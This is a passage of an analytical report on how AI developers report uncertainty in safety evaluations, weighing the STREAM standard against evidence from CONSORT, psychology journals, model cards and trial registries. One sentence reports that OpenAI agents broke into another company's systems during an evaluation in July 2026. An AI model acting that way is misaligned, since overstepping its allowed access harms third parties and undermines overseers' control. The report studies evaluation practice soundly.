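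For a smaller exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The count is more useful than "81%" alone because readers can use it to calculate an interval of about 57% to 93%. That interval is probably too narrow, since participants seem to have worked in teams and teammates are likely to share opinions.

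OpenAI has also released a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November. The figures for GPT-6 Astra therefore describe OpenAI's reporting in September.

### Error bars on developers' charts

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, describes a broader change. Over about a month, he noticed more error bars in the results that developers posted on social media. He welcomed this, but almost all the bars showed standard errors, which readers easily mistake for wider confidence intervals, and most were not clearly labeled.

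He notes, for example, that Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus its standard error. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a ± figure that its full leaderboard called only a "range". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identified its error bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. METR's tracker of time horizons was the only report he came across that used 95% confidence intervals as error bars, and he found those bars almost too faint to see.

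Anthropic gave more detail in its label, writing that it calculated error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that readers still can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. More seriously, resampling within problems suggests that Anthropic kept the set of problems fixed and redrew only the model's attempts at each one. If so, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which can be the larger part, and relabelling them as confidence intervals would not reveal the omission.

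Arawjo's observations come from his own social media feed, so they depend on whom he follows. He also gives no count from an earlier period. His examples mix AI developers with organisations that only test models, and most of them concern capability rather than safety. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's table of jailbreak results show that labelled confidence intervals are less rare than his one example suggests. His observations support the modest conclusion that some developers have started to show uncertainty without explaining what kind.

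### Why a change doesn't reveal its cause

OpenAI's new format for the virology test shows how easily an auditor could overestimate a standard's influence. Under STREAM, developers should state when they depart from a benchmark's usual method, and in 2026 OpenAI used the usual method and explained it. But SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could have switched because of SecureBio's advice without consulting STREAM.

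Outside testers also report results in their own ways. In OpenAI's report on Astra, a chart from the UK AI Security Institute includes a labelled 95% bootstrap interval for Astra's performance on mathematics problems. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, gives exact counts of challenges solved, 86 of 226 for Astra and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that includes more results from outside testers will publish better statistics even if its own staff don't change how they report theirs.

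New staff or software can also change how a company reports results. A newly hired statistician might add intervals to every table, or a testing package might print them by default. Arawjo maintains one such package, evalstats, and is considering making his fading error bars the default. If several companies adopted the same software, their reports would improve together, much as if they had all followed a standard.

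Some changes follow events, such as OpenAI's honeypot test, which it created after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Companies' legal duties also changed over the same period. The audit may also have had an effect, because Reed and colleagues sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a summary of its own scores. A later improvement could therefore be a response to this individual criticism or to the public standard.

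Developers retire tests that have become too easy, which further complicates the comparison. OpenAI has retired its older hacking tests and is considering retiring two of its four laboratory-skills tests. For the higher, Critical level of biological risk, it introduced three tests based on unpublished experiments. In one, the model must predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI set the thresholds for these tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and reports no human scores on the tests. An audit that counted human baselines would record a decline, even though OpenAI may have had good reasons for using another kind of comparison.

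The choice of reports can also create false trends. Reed and colleagues selected some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so an average set of later reports could look worse even if every company had improved. Longer reports bias scores upward in any audit that takes the best score from each report, because a company that describes more tests has more chances to describe one well.

A citation wouldn't settle whether the standards changed developers' reporting either. A developer that had already decided to publish intervals might cite STREAM to show that outsiders approved. Another might use the checklist without mentioning it.

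### A design that could separate the causes

STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which gives researchers a useful comparison. New staff, software and laws should affect the cybersecurity tests in the same reports as well, whereas STREAM should mainly affect the biological ones. If $B$ is the average quality of reporting on biological tests and $C$ is the average for cybersecurity tests, researchers could estimate STREAM's effect as

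$$\text{effect}=(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose the share of biological tests with a labelled interval rose from 20% to 60%, while the share of cybersecurity tests with one rose from 20% to 50%. STREAM's estimated effect would be 40 percentage points in a simple before-and-after comparison, but 10 in this design.

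The method assumes that the two kinds of test would have changed equally without STREAM. Researchers could check this by scoring several reports from 2024 and early 2025 to see whether the two were already changing by similar amounts. Existing collections would help them find the reports. For example, Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents model reports as trading cards so readers can compare disclosures between generations, and it includes OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-6 Astra.

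Two things could still bias the estimate downwards. A team that learns to report intervals for biology may start doing so for cybersecurity, which would hide part of STREAM's effect. Developers may also withhold more about biological tests as their models become more dangerous.

In its report on Astra, OpenAI prints labelled intervals for jailbreak tests, which STREAM doesn't cover, but not in its text on the biological benchmarks, which STREAM does cover. If the report's charts follow the same pattern, STREAM is unlikely to be the reason for the intervals. This is only a hint about whether the standard has changed reporting, because it comes from one report with no earlier figures for comparison.

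The main obstacle is the small number of tests. With ten tests in each of the four groups (biological and cybersecurity, before and after), the hypothetical effect of 10 points would have a 95% interval from about −46 to +66. Narrowing the margin to ±10 points would take about 310 independent tests in each group. Researchers would need fewer tests if they used a score across about 20 criteria, which would vary less than a yes-or-no answer about intervals. But the same people often write up several tests in a report, so the tests are not fully independent.

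Researchers could learn more from a small sample of reports by looking for details that are distinctive to STREAM. Miller, NIST and Canada's ISED all recommend measures of uncertainty, so an increase in the use of confidence intervals could have many causes. STREAM also asks developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release, whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation, and how they expect models to perform in the near future. If these details began to appear soon after August 2025, STREAM would be the most likely reason.

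Researchers could get stronger evidence by offering detailed feedback on draft reports to a random half of the companies, but there are too few companies for this experiment to work well. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose three, so the three that received feedback would have a one in 20 chance of publishing the three best reports even if the feedback had no effect.

A better experiment would randomly choose which tests within a single report to write up using the STREAM checklist. With 12 tests, there are 924 ways to choose six. The developer would use the checklist for those six and describe the others as usual, and outside readers would score all 12 without knowing which were which. Authors might apply what they learned from the checklist to the other six, so the experiment could underestimate the benefit. It would also measure only the effect of using the checklist,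 not whether publishing a voluntary standard persuades developers to use it.

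## What voluntary reporting standards achieved in medicine, psychology and machine learning

McCaslin and colleagues cite clinical medicine and machine learning as fields where reporting standards have helped. Researchers in those fields have studied whether publishing a standard changes what people report, and whether filling in a checklist does. Both questions are still open for AI developers. Evidence on statistical reporting in particular also comes from psychology, where editors have pressed authors for confidence intervals and effect sizes.

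### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The best-studied reporting standard is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist and flow diagram for reports of randomised clinical trials. An international group of researchers and journal editors published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001 and 2010. More than 600 biomedical journals endorse it, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, typically in their instructions to authors.

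*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in journals that didn't, on 27 outcomes (the 22 checklist items, four details of blinding and a total score). The table shows how much more often reports in endorsing journals included a given detail.

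| Detail in the trial report | Ratio | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers concealed upcoming group assignments | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who was eligible to take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

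Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Five differences were statistically significant at the 1% level: the first four in the table and the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher. CONSORT's item on effect sizes and their precision was not among the five. The count of 25 out of 27 overstates the evidence, because many of the outcomes come from the same trials in the same journals.

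Reporting can also be poor even when the ratio is large. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trials from December 2006, in which 75% of the reports didn't explain how researchers concealed the assignments. If 20% of reports in non-endorsing journals gave this detail, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that only 36% did in endorsing journals.

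None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals to endorse CONSORT at random. Journals that endorse it may already have had stricter editors or more careful authors, so endorsement may not have caused the difference. Three of the review's five authors also lead the group behind CONSORT, which they disclose. The review uses 99% intervals instead of the usual 95% to allow for the doubtful quality of many evaluations.

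*Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* scored abstracts from before and after the publication of a version of the CONSORT standard for abstracts. The average rose from 38.4% to 45.4% of the 18 possible points. But after the standard was published, abstracts averaged 45.9% in journals that endorsed it and 45.4% in other journals, so a journal's endorsement seems to have added little. The standard may have influenced authors wherever they published, or reporting may have been improving anyway.

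Turner and colleagues suggest that endorsement may be too weak an intervention to show what CONSORT can do. Their definition of an endorsing journal ranged from one that published an editorial expressing support to one that required authors to submit a completed checklist. They couldn't find out whether editors checked compliance, because journals rarely publish their procedures.

### Asking, reminding and checking

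Randomised trials give better evidence, because chance alone determines which manuscripts receive help. Hopewell and colleagues recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist. Editors directed authors who were revising a manuscript to a website, where half got a checklist customised to their type of trial and a tool for drawing the flow diagram, and half got only the tool. The researchers excluded 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mainly because those manuscripts didn't report randomised trials. In almost a quarter of the rest, the authors had chosen the wrong version of the checklist, so even authors who are willing to follow a standard may misjudge which one applies to their work.

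Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried to reach authors earlier. They gave half of the 130 authors a document template containing the relevant checklist items, and the other half a recommendation of which standard to use. Only 37 authors sent back a finished manuscript.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) targeted peer reviewers instead of authors. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, they emailed reviewers a list of ten important and often poorly reported items and asked them to check for each. They ran one trial with reports of results at seven journals and another with study protocols at *BMJ Open*.

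The fourth study, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), tested an added check of manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, which already asked authors for a completed CONSORT checklist. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked 12 manuscripts against eight of its core items and wrote a request for each missing detail. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the peer reviews. Another 12 manuscripts had the usual review.

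The next table puts the results on a common scale, the average percentage of assessed items that a manuscript reported adequately.

| Intervention | Manuscripts analysed | Without it | With it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customised checklist (Hopewell) | 197 | 47% | 51% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Writing template (Struthers) | 37 | 50% | 57% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Reminder to reviewers, trial results (Speich) | 243 | 67% | 69% | 3 (−3 to 8) |
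| Reminder to reviewers, protocols (Speich) | 178 | 46% | 46% | 1 (−5 to 6) |
| Expert check (Blanco) | 24 | 71% | 88% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for starting scores |

The first four interventions only prompted people. Their average gain, weighted by precision, was about three points, with an interval from roughly zero to six. Prompts may help slightly, but a large average benefit is unlikely. The expert check's gain was about 15 points larger, but the interval for this difference runs from about 1 to 30, and the studies used different journals and items.

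The trial of expert checking was small, with one journal and one checker. The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts after review, so there were no revised versions of these to score. Blanco and colleagues instead assumed scores for these six, a quarter of the outcomes. They assumed higher scores for manuscripts that had originally been worse, because they considered rejecting a badly reported trial an editorial success.

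Before review, the 24 manuscripts adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight items, even though their authors had all submitted a completed checklist. A completed checklist, including one for an AI report, is therefore weak evidence that the report contains the ticked items. The items that improved most included the one on effect sizes and their precision, which suggests that authors often had these figures but left them out until someone asked.

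A much larger trial, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), tested a journal's demand for a completed checklist from ARRIVE, a reporting standard for animal research. It randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, staff told the authors that the manuscript could not advance without the checklist. In practice, manuscripts advanced even if the authors ignored a second request, and nobody compared the checklists with the text.

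No published manuscript in either group satisfied all 38 parts of the standard. That alone is little evidence of how well manuscripts followed the standard, because a manuscript with a 90% chance of satisfying each part independently would satisfy all 38 less than 2% of the time. Compliance improved on only one part, the description of how the animals were housed and cared for, where it rose from 52.1% of manuscripts to 74.1%. The trial could have missed gains of a few points on the others, since Hair and colleagues had planned it to detect a rise from 30% to 50%.

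### Standards for medical trials of AI

CONSORT-AI, released in September 2020, extends the CONSORT checklist to trials of AI in medicine. It adds 14 items, such as which version of the algorithm the researchers used, to the 37 parts of the main checklist. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) found 65 such trials published since the extension's release. The median report satisfied 90% of the items.

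This is weak evidence that the voluntary standard worked, because only ten reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI and only three of the 52 journals recommended or required it. Counting items that didn't apply to a trial as satisfied also raised the score. Reports did much worse than the average on some important items: 20% satisfied the item on the algorithm's version, and 42% satisfied the item on whether and how anyone could get access to the system or its code.

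The results also help separate the effect of a journal's rules from the quality of its authors. Some journals required the main CONSORT checklist but not the AI extension. Their reports had a median score of 92% on the main items, compared with 81% in journals with no requirement. On the AI items, which neither group required, the medians were 86% and 79%. If that seven-point gap reflects better authors and editors in general, the requirement explains only about four of the 11 points on the main items. This is the comparison suggested earlier for STREAM, with the AI items in place of the cybersecurity tests. The calculation is crude because it uses medians from groups of 30 and 35 trials, and because requiring the main checklist might have made authors more careful about everything.

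Ko, Hwang and colleagues scored reporting more strictly in their October 2026 review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, and found much worse results. They assessed 74 reports of generative AI trials, nearly all of which used language models. They split each item into specific questions and counted it as reported only if the answer to every applicable question was yes.

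| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale, 65 trials | Ko, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 37% |
| How the AI fitted into the trial setting | 98% | 28% |
| How researchers obtained and selected input data | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor-quality input data | 63% | 0% |

The two reviews covered different trials, so the scoring rule doesn't explain all of the difference. But a fall from 97% to 12% on one item shows that an adherence score means little unless readers know the scoring rule. If an audit of AI developers changed its scoring between years, it could easily create or hide a trend.

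In both reviews, fewer than a quarter of reports fully identified the version of the AI system. STREAM recommends that developers report this information, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI, and Ko and colleagues found major technical gaps even in those.

### Confidence intervals that nobody interprets

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman used his position as an editor to ask authors for confidence intervals instead of P values. In *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think*, Fidler, Thomason and colleagues (2004) looked to medical journals for lessons that psychology could use. They examined 594 articles in the *American Journal of Public Health* from 1982 to 2000 and 110 in *Epidemiology* from 1990 and 2000.

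They found that the instruction largely succeeded in getting authors to print intervals. The disappointing result, given in the title, is that these authors did not then use the intervals to interpret their findings. An author who prints an interval from 62% to 89% and discusses only the point estimate of 79% has complied with the instruction, but readers learn nothing from the discussion about how high the true figure might be.

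The blog Data Colada looked for the same problem in psychology, in the ten most recent articles from a leading journal that cited a popular program for mediation analysis. Mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The program prints confidence intervals instead of P values, so the researchers got intervals by default. All ten articles used the intervals only to check whether they included zero, and none discussed the size of the effect or the precision of the estimate. One concluded that there was no mediation because the interval included zero, although the interval also included large effects.

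Ten articles are too few to show how common this is across psychology. A default setting in software might spread error bars quickly among AI developers, but these articles show that such a default can leave researchers' reasoning unchanged. The author who found "no mediation" made the same mistake as a developer who treats a "not statistically significant" drop in safety as no drop.

A reform at the journal *Psychological Science* produced one of the largest changes in statistical reporting. From January 2014, its guidelines encouraged authors to report effect sizes and estimates with intervals, required more detail about methods, and offered badges for open research practices such as sharing data. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) found that the share of articles with confidence intervals rose from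 28% in 2013 to 70% in 2015, and the share with openly available data rose from 3% to 39%.

The badges rewarded open practices rather than the reporting of intervals, so the journal's encouragement may have been enough to make intervals more common. Some of the 42-point rise could still reflect psychologists' wider concern in those years about how many published findings other researchers could reproduce. Significance testing remained extremely common throughout, both in *Psychological Science* and in a second journal that the study followed, so many authors must have added intervals without giving up the tests.

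*Psychological Science* was unusual in asking for better statistical reporting. *Journals' instructions to authors*, a survey of journals across the sciences, found that 3% recommended confidence intervals and 0.3% required them. It also found that 3% recommended effect sizes and 0.4% recommended reporting how the sample size was calculated. Statistical reporting may stay poor in a field because hardly any editors have asked for anything better.

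### Checklists and model cards in machine learning

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences. NeurIPS, one of the most important, introduced a programme in 2019 to make results easier to reproduce. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors completed when submitting a paper.

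All three began together, so even a clear improvement after 2018 couldn't show what the checklist contributed. The checklist also resembles the interventions that had the least effect in medicine, because authors assess their own work. Error bars have not become routine in the papers most relevant to safety evaluations. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of benchmark papers at leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, a period mostly after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure might have been lower without such checklists, and it may be higher for other kinds of paper.

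Model cards are a closer precedent for AI developers' reports, because developers write them about their own models and usually publish them without review. In October 2022, Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, hosted 74,970 models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined all of them and found cards for 32,111, or 42.8%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so models with cards averaged about 13 times as many downloads as models without them.

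The most popular models were the most likely to have model cards, and their cards were longer. This could mean that users prefer documented models, that developers take more trouble once a model becomes popular, or that large organisations both document their models and attract more users. The pattern is mildly encouraging for a voluntary standard, because these are the models that the most people depend on. But the study also found that developers left many sections of the cards empty.

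*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) shows which information was missing from a later sample of 100 cards on the same site. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 60% listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20% included any information on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's decisions. The sample was small and the researchers chose it for variety, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the whole site.

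Developers most often reported what they already knew and had reason to advertise. They less often reported limits, which take extra work to document and might put users off. Uncertainty resembles the first kind of information because a developer that has run a test can calculate a standard error with almost no extra work. It resembles the second because the result makes the developer's claims look weaker. Neither study measured how often developers reported uncertainty. None of the 11 categories in *AI Transparency Atlas* covers it, so a card that gives a score with no measure of uncertainty could count as including evaluation metrics.

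### A legal duty without enforcement

Experience with clinical trials suggests that, if voluntary standards achieve little, a law may not be enough to fix reporting either. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the trial. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified this requirement.

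DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time. Including late results raised the share to 64%, according to MJA InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*. DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving", and thought the likely reason was a lack of enforcement by regulators. The same team had earlier found a similar failure on the European register, where reporting was also a legal duty.

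These percentages show that more than half of the trials missed a legal deadline when their sponsors had little reason to expect a penalty. They don't show that a law works less well than a voluntary standard, because they measure whether results appeared at all, whereas studies of CONSORT examine published reports. Without the law, sponsors might have posted far fewer results.

Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020) reports that universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely than industry to breach the reporting rules, and that trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be reported on time. Drug companies plausibly have more to lose than universities because they need regulators' approval to sell products, and they employ staff to deal with regulators. If that is right, an AI company would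 probably respond more to a regulator whose approval it needed than to a reporting duty alone.

DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that tracks each sponsor's compliance and argued that open audits might help until enforcement improved. In January 2021, ClinicalTrials.gov reminded its users about the deadline for requesting a delay. Regulators can send notices of non-compliance and impose fines.

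### What changes between endorsement and sanction

A journal that endorses a standard tells authors what it would like them to report. Checking means comparing the report with the standard while the author can still change it. A sanction is a penalty for leaving something out, such as rejection or a fine. The three can occur separately. *PLOS ONE* threatened a sanction without checking the text, and US law allowed fines that regulators didn't impose. At *BMJ Open*, the expert's requests came in a letter from an editor who could still reject the paper, so the trial measured the effect of checking backed by a possible sanction. Every author who received such a letter returned a revised manuscript in time. An expert who sent the same requests without the editor's authority might have achieved less.

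Journals' stated policies are a poor guide to what their editors enforce. *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties* (Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues, 2026) ranked the policies of 20 journals on a six-level scale, from no mention of reporting standards to a mandatory checklist with verification and consequences. It also counted the articles that named a standard, as a percentage of the articles for which one was advisable. Among the three journals at the top level, *JAMA Ophthalmology* reached 120% (because some authors cited a standard when they didn't need to), the *American Journal of Ophthalmology* 17% and *Rheumatology* 7%.

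Across all 20 journals, the researchers found a positive correlation (0.24) between the strength of the policy and the use of standards, but it was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that enforcement fails, because with only 20 journals a moderate relationship could easily miss significance. The researchers also read the policies in October 2025, but for 15 of the journals the articles dated from 2019, when the rules may have been different. Articles may also name a standard without following it.

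Ten *Nature* journals provide better evidence that a mandatory checklist can work. They began requiring one when authors first revised a paper, and Hair and colleagues cite two studies in which reporting in these journals improved significantly compared with similar journals. The timing may have helped, because authors revising a paper for a prestigious journal are close to acceptance and have a stronger reason to do what the editor asks than authors who have just submitted a paper and may expect rejection.

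### AI developers have no editor

The most successful interventions in medicine and psychology depended on an editor who could refuse to publish. An AI developer publishes its own model report, usually on its own website, without needing outside approval. When Reed and colleagues sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind their STREAM scores, the reports had been public for months. The companies could dispute a score, but they did not have to add a missing interval. Some researchers propose that conferences refuse papers that make poorly supported safety claims, but a company could still publish the same claims in a model report.

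The nearest precedents are therefore the ones without editors. On Hugging Face, more than half the models had no card, and on ClinicalTrials.gov, more than a third of the results due were missing. Leading AI companies do better on the simplest measure, since they usually publish a report with each major model. Including what readers need in those reports is harder, and even medical journals, with editors, peer reviewers and decades of experience, have had mixed results at this.

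Developers also have a stronger interest in the result than many of the researchers whose reports these studies examined. Only 12 of the 243 trial reports in Speich and colleagues' first study had an industry sponsor. A model report describes a product that the company is about to sell or has already released, so a wide confidence interval could undermine a commercial claim or the case for releasing the model.

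A handful of companies publish most of the important AI model reports, which gives AI an advantage over medicine, where CONSORT has to reach thousands of trial teams across hundreds of journals. Blanco and colleagues' expert took 87 minutes on average to check eight items. At that rate, checking one benchmark against 20 STREAM criteria would take less than four hours, and checking all four of the laboratory-skills tests in OpenAI's report on Astra would take about two working days. Model reports are longer than trial manuscripts and come without a checklist that shows where to find each detail, so checking them would take longer than this. Even so, it would take little work compared with building and running the tests. A government institute or outside tester that already sees a model before release could do the checking, if the developer agreed to delay the report until it had dealt with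 the checker's requests.

Developers can also correct a published report more easily than a journal author can correct an article. OpenAI added its warning about the limits of clean test results six days after it released the report on Astra. An audit published within days of a model's release could therefore still improve the report, although many decisions about using the model would come before the audit.

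A standard for AI evaluations will also go out of date faster than one for clinical trials. The design of a randomised clinical trial has changed little since 1996, and CONSORT has needed only occasional revision. CONSORT-AI came out in 2020, and by 2026 Ko and colleagues found that some of its items no longer fitted the systems under test and that it had none for important details such as the standing instructions developers give a language model. Someone would have to keep revising a standard like STREAM as developers replaced multiple-choice tests with tests of agents. Auditors would then have to decide whether a company's score had changed because of its reporting or because of the revised criteria.

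## Why developers adopt reporting practices or leave them out

AI companies decide for themselves what goes into a model report and seldom explain why. Researchers have documented the costs, software and secrecy rules that could affect these decisions, but linking any of them to a particular missing uncertainty interval is mostly conjecture.

### Cost and deadlines

Tests of agents are expensive because a single task can take a model many steps and hours of computing time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, and that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. It also reports that one run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500.

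Academic researchers acknowledge that cost limits how often they repeat tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that running all 32 of its test combinations three times would cost about $7,500, so the team repeated 17 and ran the other 15 once. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark built on fruit fly research, attributes the lack of confidence intervals in several influential agent benchmarks to cost.

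Precision quickly becomes expensive because halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many independent tasks. The table is for a hypothetical test that costs $475 per attempt, the average cost per paper in PaperBench. As in Miller's example, the model's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Cost | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
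| 20 | 1 | $9,500 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 4 | $38,000 | ±15 points |
| 20 | 8 | $76,000 | ±14 points |
| 80 | 1 | $38,000 | ±11 points |

Running 20 tasks eight times each takes twice as many attempts as running 80 tasks once each, but leaves a wider margin of error. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would leave a margin of about ±13 points, because repeats don't reduce the error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, uses Miller's method with three runs of each item. A developer may still prefer repeats because writing new tasks takes work. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria for its 20 papers, so another 60 papers would need about 25,000 more.

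Repeating runs is enough if the developer only wants to know how agents perform on a fixed set of tasks, but detecting a difference half as large still takes four times as many runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling coding agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

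These prices explain why developers run few repeats, but not why they leave out confidence intervals, since the usual formula needs only the answers from a single run. *FlyAOC* calculated intervals by resampling results it already had.

Question-and-answer tests are also much cheaper than tests of agents. In 2022, running one commercial model through the 42 scenarios of HELM, a collection of language tests, cost between $85 and $10,926. Hugging Face describes the cost of evaluation as almost negligible for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. Universities and government institutes that might check the company's results find evaluation harder to afford.

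Deadlines may matter more. McCaslin and colleagues write, drawing partly on press reports, that companies produce model reports on aggressive commercial schedules and that many in-house teams and outside testers work under intense time pressure. A deadline could easily prevent a company from recruiting experts for a human baseline or checking an automated grader against people. It is a poor reason to omit an interval, which takes only a line or two of code. But if different teams write different chapters in a hurry, that might explain why OpenAI's text on Astra gives intervals for jailbreak tests and none for biology.

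### What the software prints

Testing software can report a standard error by default. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* states that most of the built-in scoring tools in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, report accuracy and the standard error. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells people who write tests for Inspect to report at least these two figures for right-or-wrong answers.

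By default, Inspect also averages repeated answers to the same question before it calculates the standard error, so they don't count as extra questions. But UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows that testers must request other corrections. The standard error doesn't account for groups of related questions unless the tester specifies the grouping. The Wilson interval is also optional, so by default a test with no failures gets a standard error of zero. The results list in Inspect's viewer shows a single number for each test, normally the accuracy.

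Such defaults may change what AI developers publish, but this is conjecture. The psychologists whose mediation software printed confidence intervals reported them but barely interpreted them. If defaults have the same effect on AI developers, their charts should mostly show plain standard errors. Arawjo saw this pattern in the charts on his social media feed, but it would also appear if developers preferred shorter error bars. A developer that uses software like Inspect already has a standard error, so the effort of calculating one can't explain leaving it out.

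### Secrecy

The risks of misuse, contaminated training data and lost trade secrets can justify withholding prompts, questions and elicitation methods, but they rarely apply to a sample size or an uncertainty interval. For example, reporting that a test had 60 questions and that the interval runs from 51% to 74% doesn't reveal the content of any question. If the score is already public, the interval only adds information about its precision.

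The industry's own guidance supports this. The public tier in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme covers how evaluators calculate their results and whether a benchmark consists of one question or a series. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, outside testers and people familiar with testing at major AI companies which of STREAM's criteria were too sensitive, then changed or removed those criteria. The published standard still requires the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty.

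SecureBio has strong reasons for secrecy because companies could train their models to pass its private biological tests. It therefore publishes only overall summary statistics, a category that includes confidence intervals.

In a few cases, security concerns can limit the statistics a developer reports. Outsiders need results for individual questions to make a paired comparison of two models, but if the questions are labeled, those results could show an attacker which hazardous topics a model knows best. The developer could avoid this by publishing the paired difference and its interval instead. If a developer publishes only an overall risk level for a dangerous model, as the Forum allows, there is no score to attach an interval to.

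### Competition and credibility

A wide confidence interval can cast doubt on a lead that a company wants to advertise. Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 72% and a rival's scored 68% on the same 200 questions. If the correlation between the two models' question scores is 0.5, the 95% interval for the four-point lead runs from −2 to +10 points, so the rival's model could be better.

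Confidence intervals can also weaken a reassuring conclusion. In one of the example answers that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A model that got 27 of 50 questions right would score 54%, below that threshold. But its Wilson interval would run from 40% to 67%, and because that range extends above 60%, a developer that reported it would have to explain why it considered the skill ruled out.

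No public evidence shows that a company left out an interval for either reason. McCaslin and colleagues cite related behaviour in general capability testing, where companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. These examples make the suspicion reasonable, but they concern which scores companies publish, not the uncertainty in those scores.

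OpenAI's report on Astra only partly fits the suspicion that developers report strategically. The company mentions statistical significance selectively, in ways that favour it. But it had little to gain by leaving the virology interval out of the report's text, so habit explains that omission better than strategy does.

Admitting uncertainty can also benefit a developer. If it publishes an interval and an outside tester later gets a score three points lower but still within that interval, readers can see that the two results are compatible. A government or business customer might then trust the developer's other figures more.

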